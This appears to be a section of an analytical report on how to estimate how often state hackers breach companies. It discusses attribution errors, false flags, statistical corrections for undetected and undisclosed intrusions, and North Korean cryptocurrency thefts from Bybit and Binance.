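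| Clue | Example from Rid and Buchanan | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The spying program Duqu shared rare code with Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges | Many groups share common tools, and hackers can copy another group's code |
| Infrastructure | US prosecutors cited the domain name servers that five Chinese officers used | Hackers can rent or hijack servers |
| Behaviour | The same officers' malware was active only in Shanghai office hours, with a break for lunch | Working hours are easy to fake |
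| Targets | Card numbers suggest criminals, and product designs suggest a competitor or a state helping one | Criminals and states can want the same files |
| Outside intelligence | Intercepted calls or emails between the people who ordered an operation | Few organisations have it, and they usually keep it secret |

Each of these clues is weak evidence alone, so investigators look for several that support the same conclusion. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used registration records to connect the online name "cpyy" to a man called Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album had a folder labelled "office", with pictures of military hats and a Shanghai building that the researcher identified as the headquarters of a Chinese military unit. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing, though they report that leading security companies disagree about the value of researching individuals.

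Outside intelligence is most useful for identifying careful hackers. In 1998 American investigators discovered Moonlight Maze, a campaign against US government agencies, defence contractors and universities. The FBI was overwhelmed at first. A military task force then added intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images to check suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment. Together these pointed to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. If so, databases built from private companies' findings will miss state involvement most often in these operations, which matter most to an AI developer.

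### Stated confidence and unattributed clusters

Careful investigators say how sure they are. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to SecurityWeek, assessed "with high confidence" that Russian military intelligence attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. Others use a less specific label. ESET's *APT Activity Report April 2026* (2026) describes operations against Taiwan's semiconductor industry and calls many of the groups it tracks "China-aligned", which could mean that a government employs the hackers, hires them or merely benefits from their work. A database with a single yes-or-no field for state involvement can't record these distinctions, so its compilers have to decide whether "aligned" counts as a yes.

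Many intrusions are never attributed. Rid and Buchanan point out that a company may skip an expensive investigation if it sees no obvious damage. This probably affects espionage more than other intrusions, since copying a file leaves the original intact. Attribution also takes time and scarce expertise, and investigators have less evidence when the hackers make few mistakes.

Security vendors group intrusions they can't yet attribute into unnamed clusters, and merge a cluster with a known group only if enough evidence connects them. In 2017 hackers hid malware in CCleaner, a clean-up program, and 2.27 million customers downloaded the infected version. Mandiant found overlaps with APT41, a Chinese group, but other Chinese groups had used one of the same tools, so it left the case unattributed, though it still suspected Chinese spies. That may be enough for estimating a base rate, because the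 analyst needs to know whether a state was responsible, not which group carried out the attack.

In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, 43 per cent of clusters were unexplained, falling outside both the financial and the espionage groups. The espionage share could therefore be anywhere from 16 per cent, if none of these were espionage, to 59 per cent, if all of them were. Dividing them in the same proportions as the other 57 per cent gives 28 per cent (16 ÷ 57), but that is a reasonable guess only if spies are as easy to identify as criminals, and they probably aren't.

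### Cases that end up under the wrong label

Mandiant's *APT41, A Dual Espionage and Cyber Crime Operation* concludes with high confidence that the group spied for the Chinese state and also hacked for personal gain. The hackers took clinical trial data from a biotech company. At a games company, they created tens of millions of dollars' worth of a game's virtual currency in under three hours. They were most active at games companies between 6 pm and 7 am Chinese time and at other targets between 2 pm and 10 pm, which suggested to Mandiant that they were moonlighting.

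The U.S. Department of Justice's *Seven International Cyber Defendants, Including “Apt41” Actors, Charged* (2020) describes a similar mixture across more than 100 victims, from the theft of source code to a ransomware attack on an anti-poverty charity. Labeling every APT41 intrusion as a state one inflates the count, because some were thefts for private profit. But excluding every games company could remove too many cases, because APT41 stole certificates from game studios to make its malware look like genuine software and used what it learned there in later attacks through software suppliers. Analysts have to classify each intrusion separately instead of labeling the whole group, and few datasets contain enough detail for that.

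Suspected state groups sometimes use ransomware, although a ransom note normally suggests a criminal. Milenkoski and Vögele, in *ChamelGang & Friends*, link a suspected Chinese espionage group to ransomware attacks in 2022 on a major Indian healthcare institution and the Brazilian presidency. They say spies might use ransomware for several reasons, including money, distraction, destroying evidence and making investigators blame someone else. Palmer (2026), in *Iran-Linked MuddyWater Poses as Ransomware Gang to Mask Espionage*, reports that an Iranian group has used the same disguise. If a victim restores its files and stops investigating, it will report a financial crime, and the databases will record the intrusion as criminal.

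Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and attribute a criminal ransomware attack to a state. Symantec's *China-linked Espionage Tools Used in Ransomware Attacks* (2025) describes an attack in late 2024 on a software company in South Asia. The attacker demanded $2 million and used a backdoor that Symantec had previously seen only in Chinese espionage. Symantec considered whether the ransom demand was a cover for spying, but the company was not an obvious intelligence target, the ransomware did little to hide the tools, and the attacker spent time negotiating. Symantec thought it most likely that one person was using an employer's tools to make money on the side. An analyst who relied on the malware alone would have counted this as a state intrusion.

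In a false-flag attack on 9 February 2018, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, from the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE, reports that within days researchers had found features they associated with hackers from China, Russia and North Korea. The strongest clue was the *Rich header*, a hidden record of the tools used to build a program. The header in the component that wiped files exactly matched the one in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group.

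Securelist, the research blog of the security company Kaspersky, showed that the header was forged. The header listed tools from Microsoft's Visual Studio 6, released in 1998, but the program contained a start-up routine that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. Kaspersky also found a copy, compiled shortly after the attack, with a header that looked genuine, probably because the hackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake it. In October 2020, 32 months after the attack, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) named officers of Russian military intelligence. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) added that the officers' unit had tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese.

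Blaming North Korea for a Russian operation would distort the rates for both countries but not the total number of state intrusions. A state operation successfully disguised as a criminal gang's would distort the base rate more, because it would be left out of that total.

North Korea places IT workers in foreign companies under false identities, mostly to earn money for the government. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American security-training company, disclosed that it had hired one as a software engineer after a background check and four video interviews. The worker had used a stolen American identity and began loading malware as soon as the work laptop arrived. KnowBe4 isolated the laptop that evening and said it had lost no data.

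Most North Korean IT workers who use false identities to get remote jobs seem to want the salary. In 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman to eight and a half years in prison for keeping company laptops at her home so that the workers using them appeared to be in the United States. The scheme involved more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million. But a worker who took the job for the salary can still copy source code, and the FBI has warned that some have used stolen code to extort their employers.

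These workers act for a government and gain access by deception, so their cases fit the definition of a state intrusion if access granted to a false identity counts as unauthorised. A count of espionage would exclude most of them. It is best to report them separately, because hundreds of payroll frauds could otherwise obscure a much smaller number of technology thefts. An AI developer that hires remote engineers is exposed to both payroll fraud and technology theft.

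### State actors and espionage motives

As these cases show, who broke in and why are two different variables. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) gives enough figures for a rough cross-tabulation. State-sponsored actors accounted for 15 per cent of external actors, espionage was a motive in 17 per cent of breaches, and 74 per cent of the state-sponsored actors had an espionage motive. If all three percentages described the same 100 breaches, which is only approximately true, the breakdown would be:

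| | Espionage a motive | No espionage motive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State actor | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| Other actor | 6 | 79 | 85 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The totals of 15 state breaches and 17 espionage breaches are close, but they cover partly different incidents. An analyst who attributed only the espionage breaches to states would miss four of the 15 state breaches and add six others. Companies spying on rivals could be behind some of those six, and states that Verizon's coders had no good grounds to name could be behind others.

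### Correcting a share for wrong labels

If the error rates are known, an analyst can correct a share for them. Epidemiologists do the same when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction is

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The *observed share* is the fraction of intrusions that investigators label as state intrusions, and the *true share* is the fraction that states actually carried out. *Sensitivity* is the probability that investigators give a real state intrusion the state label. *Specificity* is the probability that they correctly withhold it from an intrusion by anyone else. The formula follows from the two ways of getting the label:

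observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

If investigators attribute 16 per cent of intrusions to states, with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.98, the true share is (0.16 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.58, or about 24 per cent. Of 1,000 intrusions, states carry out about 241. Investigators correctly attribute 145 of those to states and miss 96. They also wrongly blame states for 15 of the other 759, so they attribute 160 to states in total.

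At this level, the estimated true share depends mostly on sensitivity. Lowering sensitivity to 0.4 raises the estimate to 37 per cent, and raising it to 0.9 brings the estimate back to 16 per cent, because the two kinds of error then almost cancel. Lowering specificity to 0.95, with sensitivity still at 0.6, reduces the estimate only to 20 per cent.

When the observed share is small, the estimate depends heavily on specificity. If investigators attribute 3 per cent of intrusions to states and specificity is 0.95, the numerator is 0.03 + 0.95 − 1 = −0.02. With a sensitivity of 0.6, the estimated true share is about −4 per cent, which is impossible. A 5 per cent false-positive rate would produce a 5 per cent observed share even if states had done nothing, so false positives could account for all the intrusions attributed to states. This doesn't prove that there were no state intrusions. Either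 chance kept the number of false positives low, or specificity was higher than 0.95.

The formula also assumes that error rates are the same for every group of victims, but Verizon's figures suggest they differ. In the table above, 79 of the 85 breaches by other actors had no espionage motive, so espionage as a sign of a state has a specificity of 0.93. In Northern America, espionage was a motive in 3 per cent of breaches in the 2026 edition, and applying the same specificity there again gives a negative share of state breaches. The indictments describe many state thefts from American firms, so the specificity calculated from worldwide data is probably wrong for that region.

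Investigators' expectations could cause similar differences between industries. Rid and Buchanan warn that analysts and their managers may interpret evidence to fit what they already believe. An investigator who finds an intruder at a chip designer or an AI developer may suspect China sooner than one who finds the same malware at a dental practice. This would raise sensitivity at technology firms but lower specificity, so error rates from general caseloads may not apply to them.

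### Evidence on the real error rates

The 0.6 and 0.98 are invented. Measuring the real values requires cases in which someone later learns for certain who was responsible for an intrusion, and those are rare and unrepresentative. The i-Soon leak provided one such check and supported the vendors that had been tracking the company's hackers. But it gave no information about state intrusions that vendors had attributed to criminals.

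Olympic Destroyer allows a small comparison between vendors. Some researchers noticed similarities to Chinese hackers and others to Lazarus. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published five days after the attack, found many leads but no conclusive answer. In *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer*, Rascagneres and Lee judged the evidence contradictory without help from traditional intelligence. Such caution raises specificity but lowers sensitivity, because it avoids false accusations but leaves real state operations unlabelled. The case can't supply a typical error rate, since the hackers set out to deceive investigators and the attack is famous because they nearly succeeded.

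*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) offers broader but only indirect evidence about attribution. It compared the technical indicators, such as malicious internet addresses, that two leading vendors supplied for the same 22 hacking groups. On average, only 2.5 to 4 per cent of the indicators overlapped. Both vendors could still be right about the groups, since they monitor different customers. But if they share hardly any evidence, their agreement on a group's name is weaker confirmation than it looks.

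Egloff is more optimistic in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, arguing that states have become better at attribution and that much of the significant activity now has a named culprit. That seems right for major incidents, which attract the most effort, but a quiet theft from a mid-sized technology firm may get only a few days of one investigator's time. Researchers could test attribution directly by giving several vendors the same evidence from old cases, including ordinary criminal ones, that a leak or guilty plea has since settled, and counting how often each vendor is right.

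## Correcting for undetected and undisclosed intrusions

Better attribution improves a count only for the intrusions that somebody has discovered and reported. Intrusions missing from the records are called the *dark figure*. Defenders will discover some of these later and will never discover others. The victim or the authorities already know about the rest but haven't disclosed them. Each of these three groups needs its own correction.

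An intrusion can go undetected at first and then remain undisclosed after it is detected. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) reports that F5, an American company that makes network equipment, discovered on 9 August 2025 that a state's hackers had broken in. They had kept long-term access and stolen source code. According to a letter to the company from US senator Bill Cassidy, the hackers may have been inside since 2023, which would mean they went undetected for at least 19 months. F5 told the public 67 days after discovering the intrusion.

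### Intrusions that nobody has found yet

A count of the intrusions that began in a given year is incomplete when the year ends, because defenders have had little time to find the latest ones. This loss is called *right truncation*, and its size depends on how long discovery takes. In Mandiant's espionage cases, the median was 122 days. Suppose that intrusions begin evenly through the year and that defenders have the same chance of finding each one on every day it stays hidden, which means that delays follow an exponential distribution. If h is the daily rate of discovery and T is 365 days, then by the end of the year

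share found = 1 − (1 − exp(−hT)) / (hT).

The formula averages over the year's intrusions because defenders had almost a year to find those from January and only days to find those from December. A median of 122 days gives h = ln 2 / 122, or about 0.0057 a day, and a share detected of 58 per cent. An analyst who has counted 50 intrusions should multiply by about 1.7 and estimate 86. With the 393-day mean from the BRICKSTORM cases, h is 1/393, the share detected is 35 per cent, and the multiplier is about 2.9, which gives an estimate of 143.

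Waiting until the end of the following year makes the correction much smaller. By then, defenders would have found 95 per cent of the intrusions with the shorter delay and 74 per cent of those with the longer one, so the multipliers fall to 1.06 and 1.35.

Counts by date of discovery, such as Mandiant's caseload, need a different correction. If the number of intrusions per year and the delays before discovery are both steady, old intrusions discovered this year offset new ones still hidden, and the count needs no correction for delay. But if intrusions double every year and take an average of 393 days to find, the number discovered in a year is only 57 per cent of the number that began that year.

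The assumption that the recorded delays are typical is the weakest, because they come only from intrusions that somebody found. Suppose the true average delay is 393 days, but an analyst measures it only from intrusions that began and were discovered in the same year. That sample leaves out the slower discoveries, so the measured average would be about 104 days, and the formula would give a multiplier of 1.4 instead of 2.9.

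Insurers have a method that doesn't assume an exponential distribution. They arrange incidents in a table with a row for each period in which incidents occurred and a column for each length of delay. The table is called a *run-off triangle* because its recent rows are incomplete. Insurers use the older rows to estimate how many more reports to expect. Avanzi and colleagues applied this method to personal-data breaches and let the pattern of delays change over time. The method would also work for espionage, but it would need many more dated cases than the public record contains.

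For a count of public cases, the relevant delay runs until publication. *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017) covers 430 notification letters about personal-data breaches from four US states in 2014. The letters went out an average of 102 days after the breach and 44 days after the organisation discovered it.

### Intrusions that nobody will ever find

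Waiting doesn't help count intrusions in which a spy copies the files, leaves, and is never noticed. Dwell times are also almost useless for estimating how many of these there are. If evidence disappears when intruders leave, and they leave at the same rate as defenders find them, half of all intrusions are never discovered. If they leave three times as fast as defenders find them, three-quarters are never discovered. The recorded median dwell time could be 122 days in both cases. In practice, some evidence remains after intruders leave, but a company that keeps its logs for 90 days may not have it for long.

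### Estimating a hidden total from overlapping lists

*Capture–recapture*, a method that biologists developed to count animals, offers a way to estimate a total that nobody can observe. Suppose one security company lists 40 victims of state hackers, another lists 30, and 10 victims are on both lists. The second company found 10 of the first company's 40 victims, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all victims, its 30 imply a total of 120. In general,

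estimated total = (size of list A × size of list B) / number on both lists.

The two lists contain 60 different victims (40 + 30 − 10), so the other 60 are missing from both. Chapman's formula, a common adjustment for small numbers, lowers the total to about 115.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which uses a related method to study deaths in Gaza, sets out the classic assumptions. Both lists must draw from the same fixed population, every member must have an equal chance of being listed, the lists must be independent, and entries must be matched without errors. Lists of state intrusions could easily violate all four assumptions.

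The most obvious problem is that the lists may not be independent. Security companies read each other's reports and search for the same malware, so an intrusion on one list is more likely to be on the other. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Specialisation has the opposite effect. If one company mostly protects banks in Europe and the other chip designers in Asia, their lists will overlap little even if they have found nearly everything between them, and the estimate will be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes this problem in an earlier study that counted citations by searching for labels and for names. Authors need only one of the two to cite something, so the searches overlapped little and the estimate was too high.

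The size of either error depends on how strongly the lists are related. In the example, 30 victims are only on the first list, 20 are only on the second and 10 are on both. If being on one list multiplies the odds of being on the other by θ, then

missing from both lists = θ × (30 × 20) / 10 = 60θ.

If the lists are independent, θ is 1 and the total is 120. If θ is 2, 120 victims are missing and the total is 180. If θ is 0.5, only 30 are missing and the total is 90. Nothing in the lists shows which value is right. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), which considers the method for incomplete computer logs, points out that the total always depends on an assumption that the data can't test. It also describes the more cautious approach of setting limits on the dependence and reporting a range.

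Unequal chances of detection usually make the estimate too low. If neither company can detect the most careful hackers at all, those hackers' victims appear on neither list and add nothing to the estimate. The method can therefore estimate how many detectable intrusions both companies missed, but not how many intrusions were impossible to detect.

Matching errors, by contrast, mostly inflate the estimate. Vendors often identify a victim only by a phrase such as "a US aerospace company". If the analyst therefore fails to recognise three of the 10 shared victims, the apparent overlap falls to seven and the estimate rises from 120 to 171.

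### A Dutch test on ransomware

The best application of this method to hacking concerns criminals. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) matched police reports in the Netherlands from 2019 to 2022 with the cases of a leading incident-response company and with the websites where ransomware gangs name victims who don't pay. The three lists together contained 57 attacks on companies with more than 250 employees. The paper estimates that they missed another 81, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 55 to 123. By this estimate, the lists captured about 41 per cent of attacks on large companies, which implies a multiplier of 2.4.

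In the data from Meurs and colleagues, the police list had 48 large companies, the incident-response list had 11, and 10 were on both. The simple formula gives a total of 53 from these two lists, but the three lists together already contain 57. The estimate is too low, evidently because companies that hire professional investigators also tend to go to the police. Having three lists makes it possible to estimate the dependence between pairs, and Meurs and colleagues used a statistical model that does this.

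The result also depends on which pairs of sources the model treats as related. Allowing for a link between police reports and the gangs' websites raised the estimate of missing attacks from 81 to 169, which makes the multiplier for large companies 4.0. One standard measure of fit slightly favoured the original model, and another slightly favoured the new one. Meurs and colleagues traced the instability to the data on small companies and got 81 again after excluding them. This is a fair but not conclusive reason to prefer the lower figure.

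They also compared their results with a survey of businesses by the national statistics office. The survey found that about 3.2 per cent of large companies suffered a ransomware attack each year, whereas their estimate was 1.3 per cent. They consider the two consistent, but this seems to be a mistake, because their confidence interval appears to cover four years of missing attacks, while the survey's rates are for single years. The survey's rate may be too high, because respondents may have included failed attacks and disruption at their suppliers. If it were right for all four years, the lists would have included only about 17 per cent of attacks on large companies, and the multiplier would be about six.

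Ransomware is also easy to detect because victims can't open their files. An equivalent study of espionage would have fewer cases and less reliable matching, and it would miss every intrusion that left no trace.

### Checking public reports against the hackers' records

A leaked list of victims allows a more direct estimate. A researcher could count how many of the victims in the 78 i-Soon entries that BfV analysed had appeared in public reports of state hacking before the leak. If 12 had, for example, the public record would have captured 15 per cent of them, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 9 to 25 per cent. That interval implies a multiplier between 4 and 11.

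The 12 is invented, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison for i-Soon. A real comparison would need to match the date as well as the victim, since several groups may have hacked the same ministry. It would also measure detection and disclosure together. To separate them, vendors would have to check their private records for intrusions they had found but not published.

The FBI made a similar comparison for criminal attacks after its agents spent seven months inside the systems of the Hive ransomware gang, in an operation that ended in January 2023. According to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023), the FBI's director estimated that only about 20 per cent of Hive's victims had reported a problem to law enforcement. This implies multiplying the number of reported attacks by about five. Ransomware victims generally know they have been attacked, so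 the multiplier corrects almost entirely for undisclosed attacks rather than undetected ones. Hive mostly attacked schools, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, so the figure may not apply to technology companies.

Criminal marketplaces can also provide evidence of breaches that victims haven't disclosed. Brau, Itkonen and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Web and Capital Markets*, found that activity on the dark web, the hidden part of the internet where criminals trade stolen data, rises before companies disclose breaches. They infer that many breaches happen substantially earlier than companies report. This method is unlikely to work for most espionage, because a government has no reason to sell a stolen chip design.

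### Intrusions that victims keep quiet about

The best evidence on the disclosure of state intrusions comes from a US Senate investigation of companies that help the military move troops and equipment. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors* found at least 20 successful intrusions by sophisticated hackers in roughly a year beginning in June 2012. Investigators attributed all of them to China, and the military command that relied on these companies had learned of only two.

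The command had been adding a reporting requirement to its contracts since 2010, and more than 80 companies were subject to it. By August 2013 the command had received two reports, both from companies that didn't believe they had to report. Contractors had interpreted the requirement narrowly, for example as covering only intrusions that affected military data. One technology contractor had suffered 24 intrusions of various kinds, but the command had never activated the contractor's reporting clause. The FBI and other agencies knew of many of the intrusions but often didn't realise that the victims worked for the command.

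The companies disclosed two of the 20 intrusions, or 10 per cent, to a customer with a contractual right to know. The public presumably learned of even fewer at the time. The committee asked 11 contractors directly, and eight said they knew of no intrusions, though the committee noted that this didn't mean there had been none. Twenty intrusions among some 80 companies is about one a year for every four companies, but three companies accounted for 11 of the 20.

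Companies may be most reluctant to disclose the worst attacks. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) studied attacks on listed companies between 2010 and 2015. Share prices fell by an average of 0.72 per cent in the month after a company immediately disclosed an attack, and by 3.56 per cent in the month after outsiders discovered one that the company had hidden. From this difference, the paper estimates that managers disclose an attack only when investors already see at least a 40 per cent chance that one has happened.

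The larger fall could partly be a punishment for secrecy. But the hidden attacks also looked worse on two other measures, the companies' own damage estimates and an index based on what the hackers took, so the conclusion is plausible. The 40 per cent is a level of suspicion, not the share of attacks that companies disclose, so it can't be turned into a multiplier. The study also includes only hidden attacks that eventually came to light, and the theft of a design may never do so.

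The US securities rule on material incidents, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, puts more pressure on listed companies. They must describe an incident publicly within four business days of deciding that it is material, not of discovering it, as Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, so a theft that would be material at a small chip designer might not be at a company the size of Google.

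The rule also lets the US Justice Department delay a disclosure that would endanger national security or public safety. F5 said in its filing that the department had approved a delay on 12 September 2025. State intrusions are probably more likely than ordinary criminal ones to qualify for a delay, so recent filings may underrepresent them.

Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counts only 41 companies that had disclosed incidents on Form 8-K since April 2024. Of these, 15 used Item 1.05, which is mandatory, and 26 used Item 8.01, which is voluntary and has no deadline. An analyst who searched only for Item 1.05 would miss almost two-thirds of the companies. Item 1.05 may not last, because banking and securities trade groups want the SEC to abolish it. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) argues that the older, more general disclosure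 rules are adequate.

Stricter disclosure rules seem to make more breaches public. Bisogni and colleagues compared US states' laws on personal-data breaches. They found 43 per cent more reported breaches where attorneys general published the notices, and 21 per cent fewer where companies could stay silent if they judged that customers were unlikely to be harmed. They estimate that the public would have heard of 1,264 breaches in 2015, instead of 781, if every state had had the strictest version of the rules they studied. That is a multiplier of 1.6 for gaps in the law alone, and it excludes breaches that companies illegally failed to report or never noticed.

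### How large the multiplier should be

| Evidence | What it measures | Share | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate inquiry, 2012–13 | Known Chinese intrusions that reached the military customer | 10% | 10 |
| Hive ransomware gang | Victims that told law enforcement | about 20% | 5 |
| Meurs and colleagues | Attacks on large Dutch companies that appeared on any of three lists | 41% | 2.4 |
| Bisogni and colleagues | Breaches made public, compared with the number under the strictest rules | 62% | 1.6 |

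The Senate figure is the only one in the table about state hackers, but it covers a small group of companies and is more than a decade old. The Bisogni figure is too narrow to use here because it covers only gaps in laws on personal data. The other three suggest a disclosure probability of 10 to 40 per cent for state intrusions into technology companies. The low end also fits the testimony of RAND's experts.

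The probability that defenders ever detect an intrusion is much less certain. A range of 30 to 80 per cent seems reasonable, but this is a judgement, because no dataset measures it. Combining it with the disclosure range of 10 to 40 per cent gives a multiplier between about 3, or 1 / (0.8 × 0.4), and about 33, or 1 / (0.3 × 0.1). A detection probability of 50 per cent and a disclosure probability of 20 per cent give a multiplier of 10, which is a sensible central value.

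The range of roughly 3 to 30 applies to counts of publicly known intrusions that began several years ago. For intrusions that began in the latest year, late discovery adds a further factor of 1.7 to 2.9, which raises the range to between 5 and almost 100. Neither range allows for wrong attribution or for cases that a database's compilers overlooked. An investigator's private caseload needs no correction for undisclosed intrusions, and a list from the hackers' own files needs no correction for undisclosed or undetected ones, though both can be incomplete in other ways.

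A single multiplier also hides large differences between hackers. Suppose there are 80 crude intrusions, of which defenders find 60 per cent and disclose 40 per cent of those, and 20 careful ones, of which they find 20 per cent and disclose 10 per cent of those. The public then hears of about 19 crude intrusions and, on average, 0.4 careful ones. The correct multiplier is about 5 for the whole group but 50 for the careful intrusions. An analyst who used 5 for the careful intrusions would estimate two of them instead of 20.

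If the public record contains no state intrusions into a group of companies, multiplying that count by a correction factor of 3 or 30 still gives zero. Estimating a rate for such a group requires a method that also accounts for the number of companies and how long they were observed.

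## North Korean theft from cryptocurrency firms

North Korean hackers steal cryptocurrency to earn money for their government. These thefts are better measured than any other kind of state theft from companies because they are harder to miss or conceal than espionage. An exchange, which holds and trades cryptocurrency for its customers, usually notices within minutes that money is leaving its wallets, and it can't hide a large loss for long if customers want to withdraw. The transfers also appear on a blockchain, a public ledger, where tracing companies such as Chainalysis, Elliptic and TRM Labs can follow them without the victim's help. A large theft is therefore almost certain to be detected and disclosed, whereas perhaps one in ten state intrusions into technology companies ever becomes public.

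Attribution still matters, but it is unusually fast. Money began leaving Binance, the world's largest exchange, on the afternoon of 29 October 2026. About eight hours later Chainalysis blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state group, according to 品傳媒's *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026), and the FBI did the same within days. By comparison, the US government took 32 months to name the officers behind Olympic Destroyer. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) bases the attribution on ledger activity in the first hours. One clue was that the thieves mixed the money with the proceeds of a September theft from Bitget, another exchange. Investigators had also blamed that theft on North Korea.

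North Korea denies the Binance theft. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, says TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese money launderers, so people who think they are watching North Koreans on the ledger are often watching the launderers (quoted in Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). If the same launderers also work for ordinary criminals, their habits on the ledger could lead investigators to blame North Korea for someone else's theft.

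### Yearly totals

Chainalysis publishes the most widely quoted annual estimates of North Korean cryptocurrency theft. The Record reported its figures for 2023 and 2024, and Asia Times republished its analysis of 2025. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* gives a second estimate for 2025. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* covers 100 thefts since 2017. The FBI names the culprits in individual thefts but doesn't publish a comparable annual total.

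A UN Panel of Experts investigated 58 suspected attacks from 2017 to 2023, worth about $3 billion. After a Russian veto ended the panel's work in 2024, eleven countries formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace it, and that team has also kept a count.

| Period | Who counted | Value | Thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Chainalysis | $0.66 billion | 20 |
| 2024 | Chainalysis | $1.34 billion | 47 |
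| 2024 | Monitoring Team | About $1.2 billion | – |
| 2025 | Chainalysis | $2.02 billion | About 12 |
| 2025 | *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* | $2.06 billion | 79 |
| 2025, to early October | Elliptic | Over $2 billion | More than 30 |
| 2025, to September | Monitoring Team | About $1.65 billion | – |
| 2026, to 30 October | TRM Labs | $7.4 billion | – |

The figure of 12 thefts is inferred from Chainalysis' statement that it knew of 74 per cent fewer attacks in 2025 than in 2024. Two counts for 2025 therefore agree to within 2 per cent on the value stolen but differ more than sixfold on the number of thefts. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* explains that mainstream counts leave out hundreds of small thefts from individuals, company founders and minor projects. The totals are consistent with this explanation, because if the longer list contains everything on the shorter one, its 67 extra thefts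 brought in only about $40 million, an average of $0.6 million each.

A few large thefts make up most of the value stolen, so a mistake about one of them changes the total much more than adding small thefts does. Chainalysis first estimated that North Korea stole $1 billion in 2023, then cut that by a third because it decided that other hackers had probably carried out some of the larger thefts. Its count stayed at 20 because it had found smaller North Korean thefts to replace them, according to Security Boulevard's *North Korean Hackers Stole $1.34 Billion in Crypto in 2024* (2024). Disagreements about who carried out large thefts may also explain why Chainalysis' total for all years up to 2025, $6.75 billion, is a quarter higher than the $5.4 billion that TRM's figures imply.

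A base rate depends on the counts of attacks, which are the less reliable part of these data. Chainalysis suggests that North Korea slowed down after one huge theft in early 2025 to concentrate on laundering the proceeds. But it also concedes that the known attacks may be only the most visible ones, and a fall from 47 to 12 is hard to accept when another count for the same year is 79.

Chainalysis' figures for 2026 must include the Binance theft, although news reports didn't make this clear. *전 세계 코인 해킹 피해 89%가 북한 연관…5년간 18조원 탈취 추정* (이, 2026) gives Chainalysis' total for 2021 to 29 October 2026 as $13.24 billion. Subtracting the $6.75 billion for all years up to 2025 leaves at least $6.5 billion for 2026, but without Binance, North Korea's thefts that year came to only about $1 billion. At Chainalysis' average of $186 million per attack, $6.5 billion implies about 35 attacks.

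### Bybit and Binance

On 21 February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in ether, a cryptocurrency, from the Dubai-based exchange Bybit. That was around 44 per cent of all the cryptocurrency stolen that year and almost three-quarters of the amount stolen by North Korea. Garcia (2025) puts North Korea's share of the year's total at 59 per cent, while Chainalysis' figure of 76 per cent excludes thefts from personal wallets.

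The ether was in a *cold wallet*, whose keys the owner keeps offline, and several Bybit staff had to approve each transfer. They did so through a web page run by an outside supplier, Safe. The hackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer about two and a half weeks earlier, and they used that access to alter the page. Bybit's staff saw a routine transfer and approved it, but the transaction they signed gave the hackers control of the wallet. Requiring several approvals didn't help, because everyone who checked the transfer relied on the same page.

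The hackers emptied the wallet within minutes. Over the next two days, they or their launderers moved at least $160 million through laundering channels. Bybit's chief executive said they had converted 83 per cent of the ether into bitcoin by 4 March. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea on 26 February, only five days after the theft, but this was too late to stop much of the laundering.

The Binance theft was four times larger, and Binance has described the earlier stages in more detail. According to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026), an engineer downloaded a fake installer for an AI coding tool in June. Binance found the malware and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned useful details about the development team. By September they had compromised another engineer's computer through a fake job interview with malware in the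 assignment. They took over two more devices from 20 October and reached the wallet systems by 29 October. Binance's security software missed the September malware, and the company was alerted only when large sums began to leave.

The thieves took most of the money in about 20 minutes. They then hurried to exchange *stablecoins*, which their issuers can freeze, for currencies that nobody can freeze. In their haste they swapped $325 million of stablecoins for $285 million of ether, losing 12 per cent. The first freezes came within an hour of the theft, and freezes eventually covered about $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent of the total.

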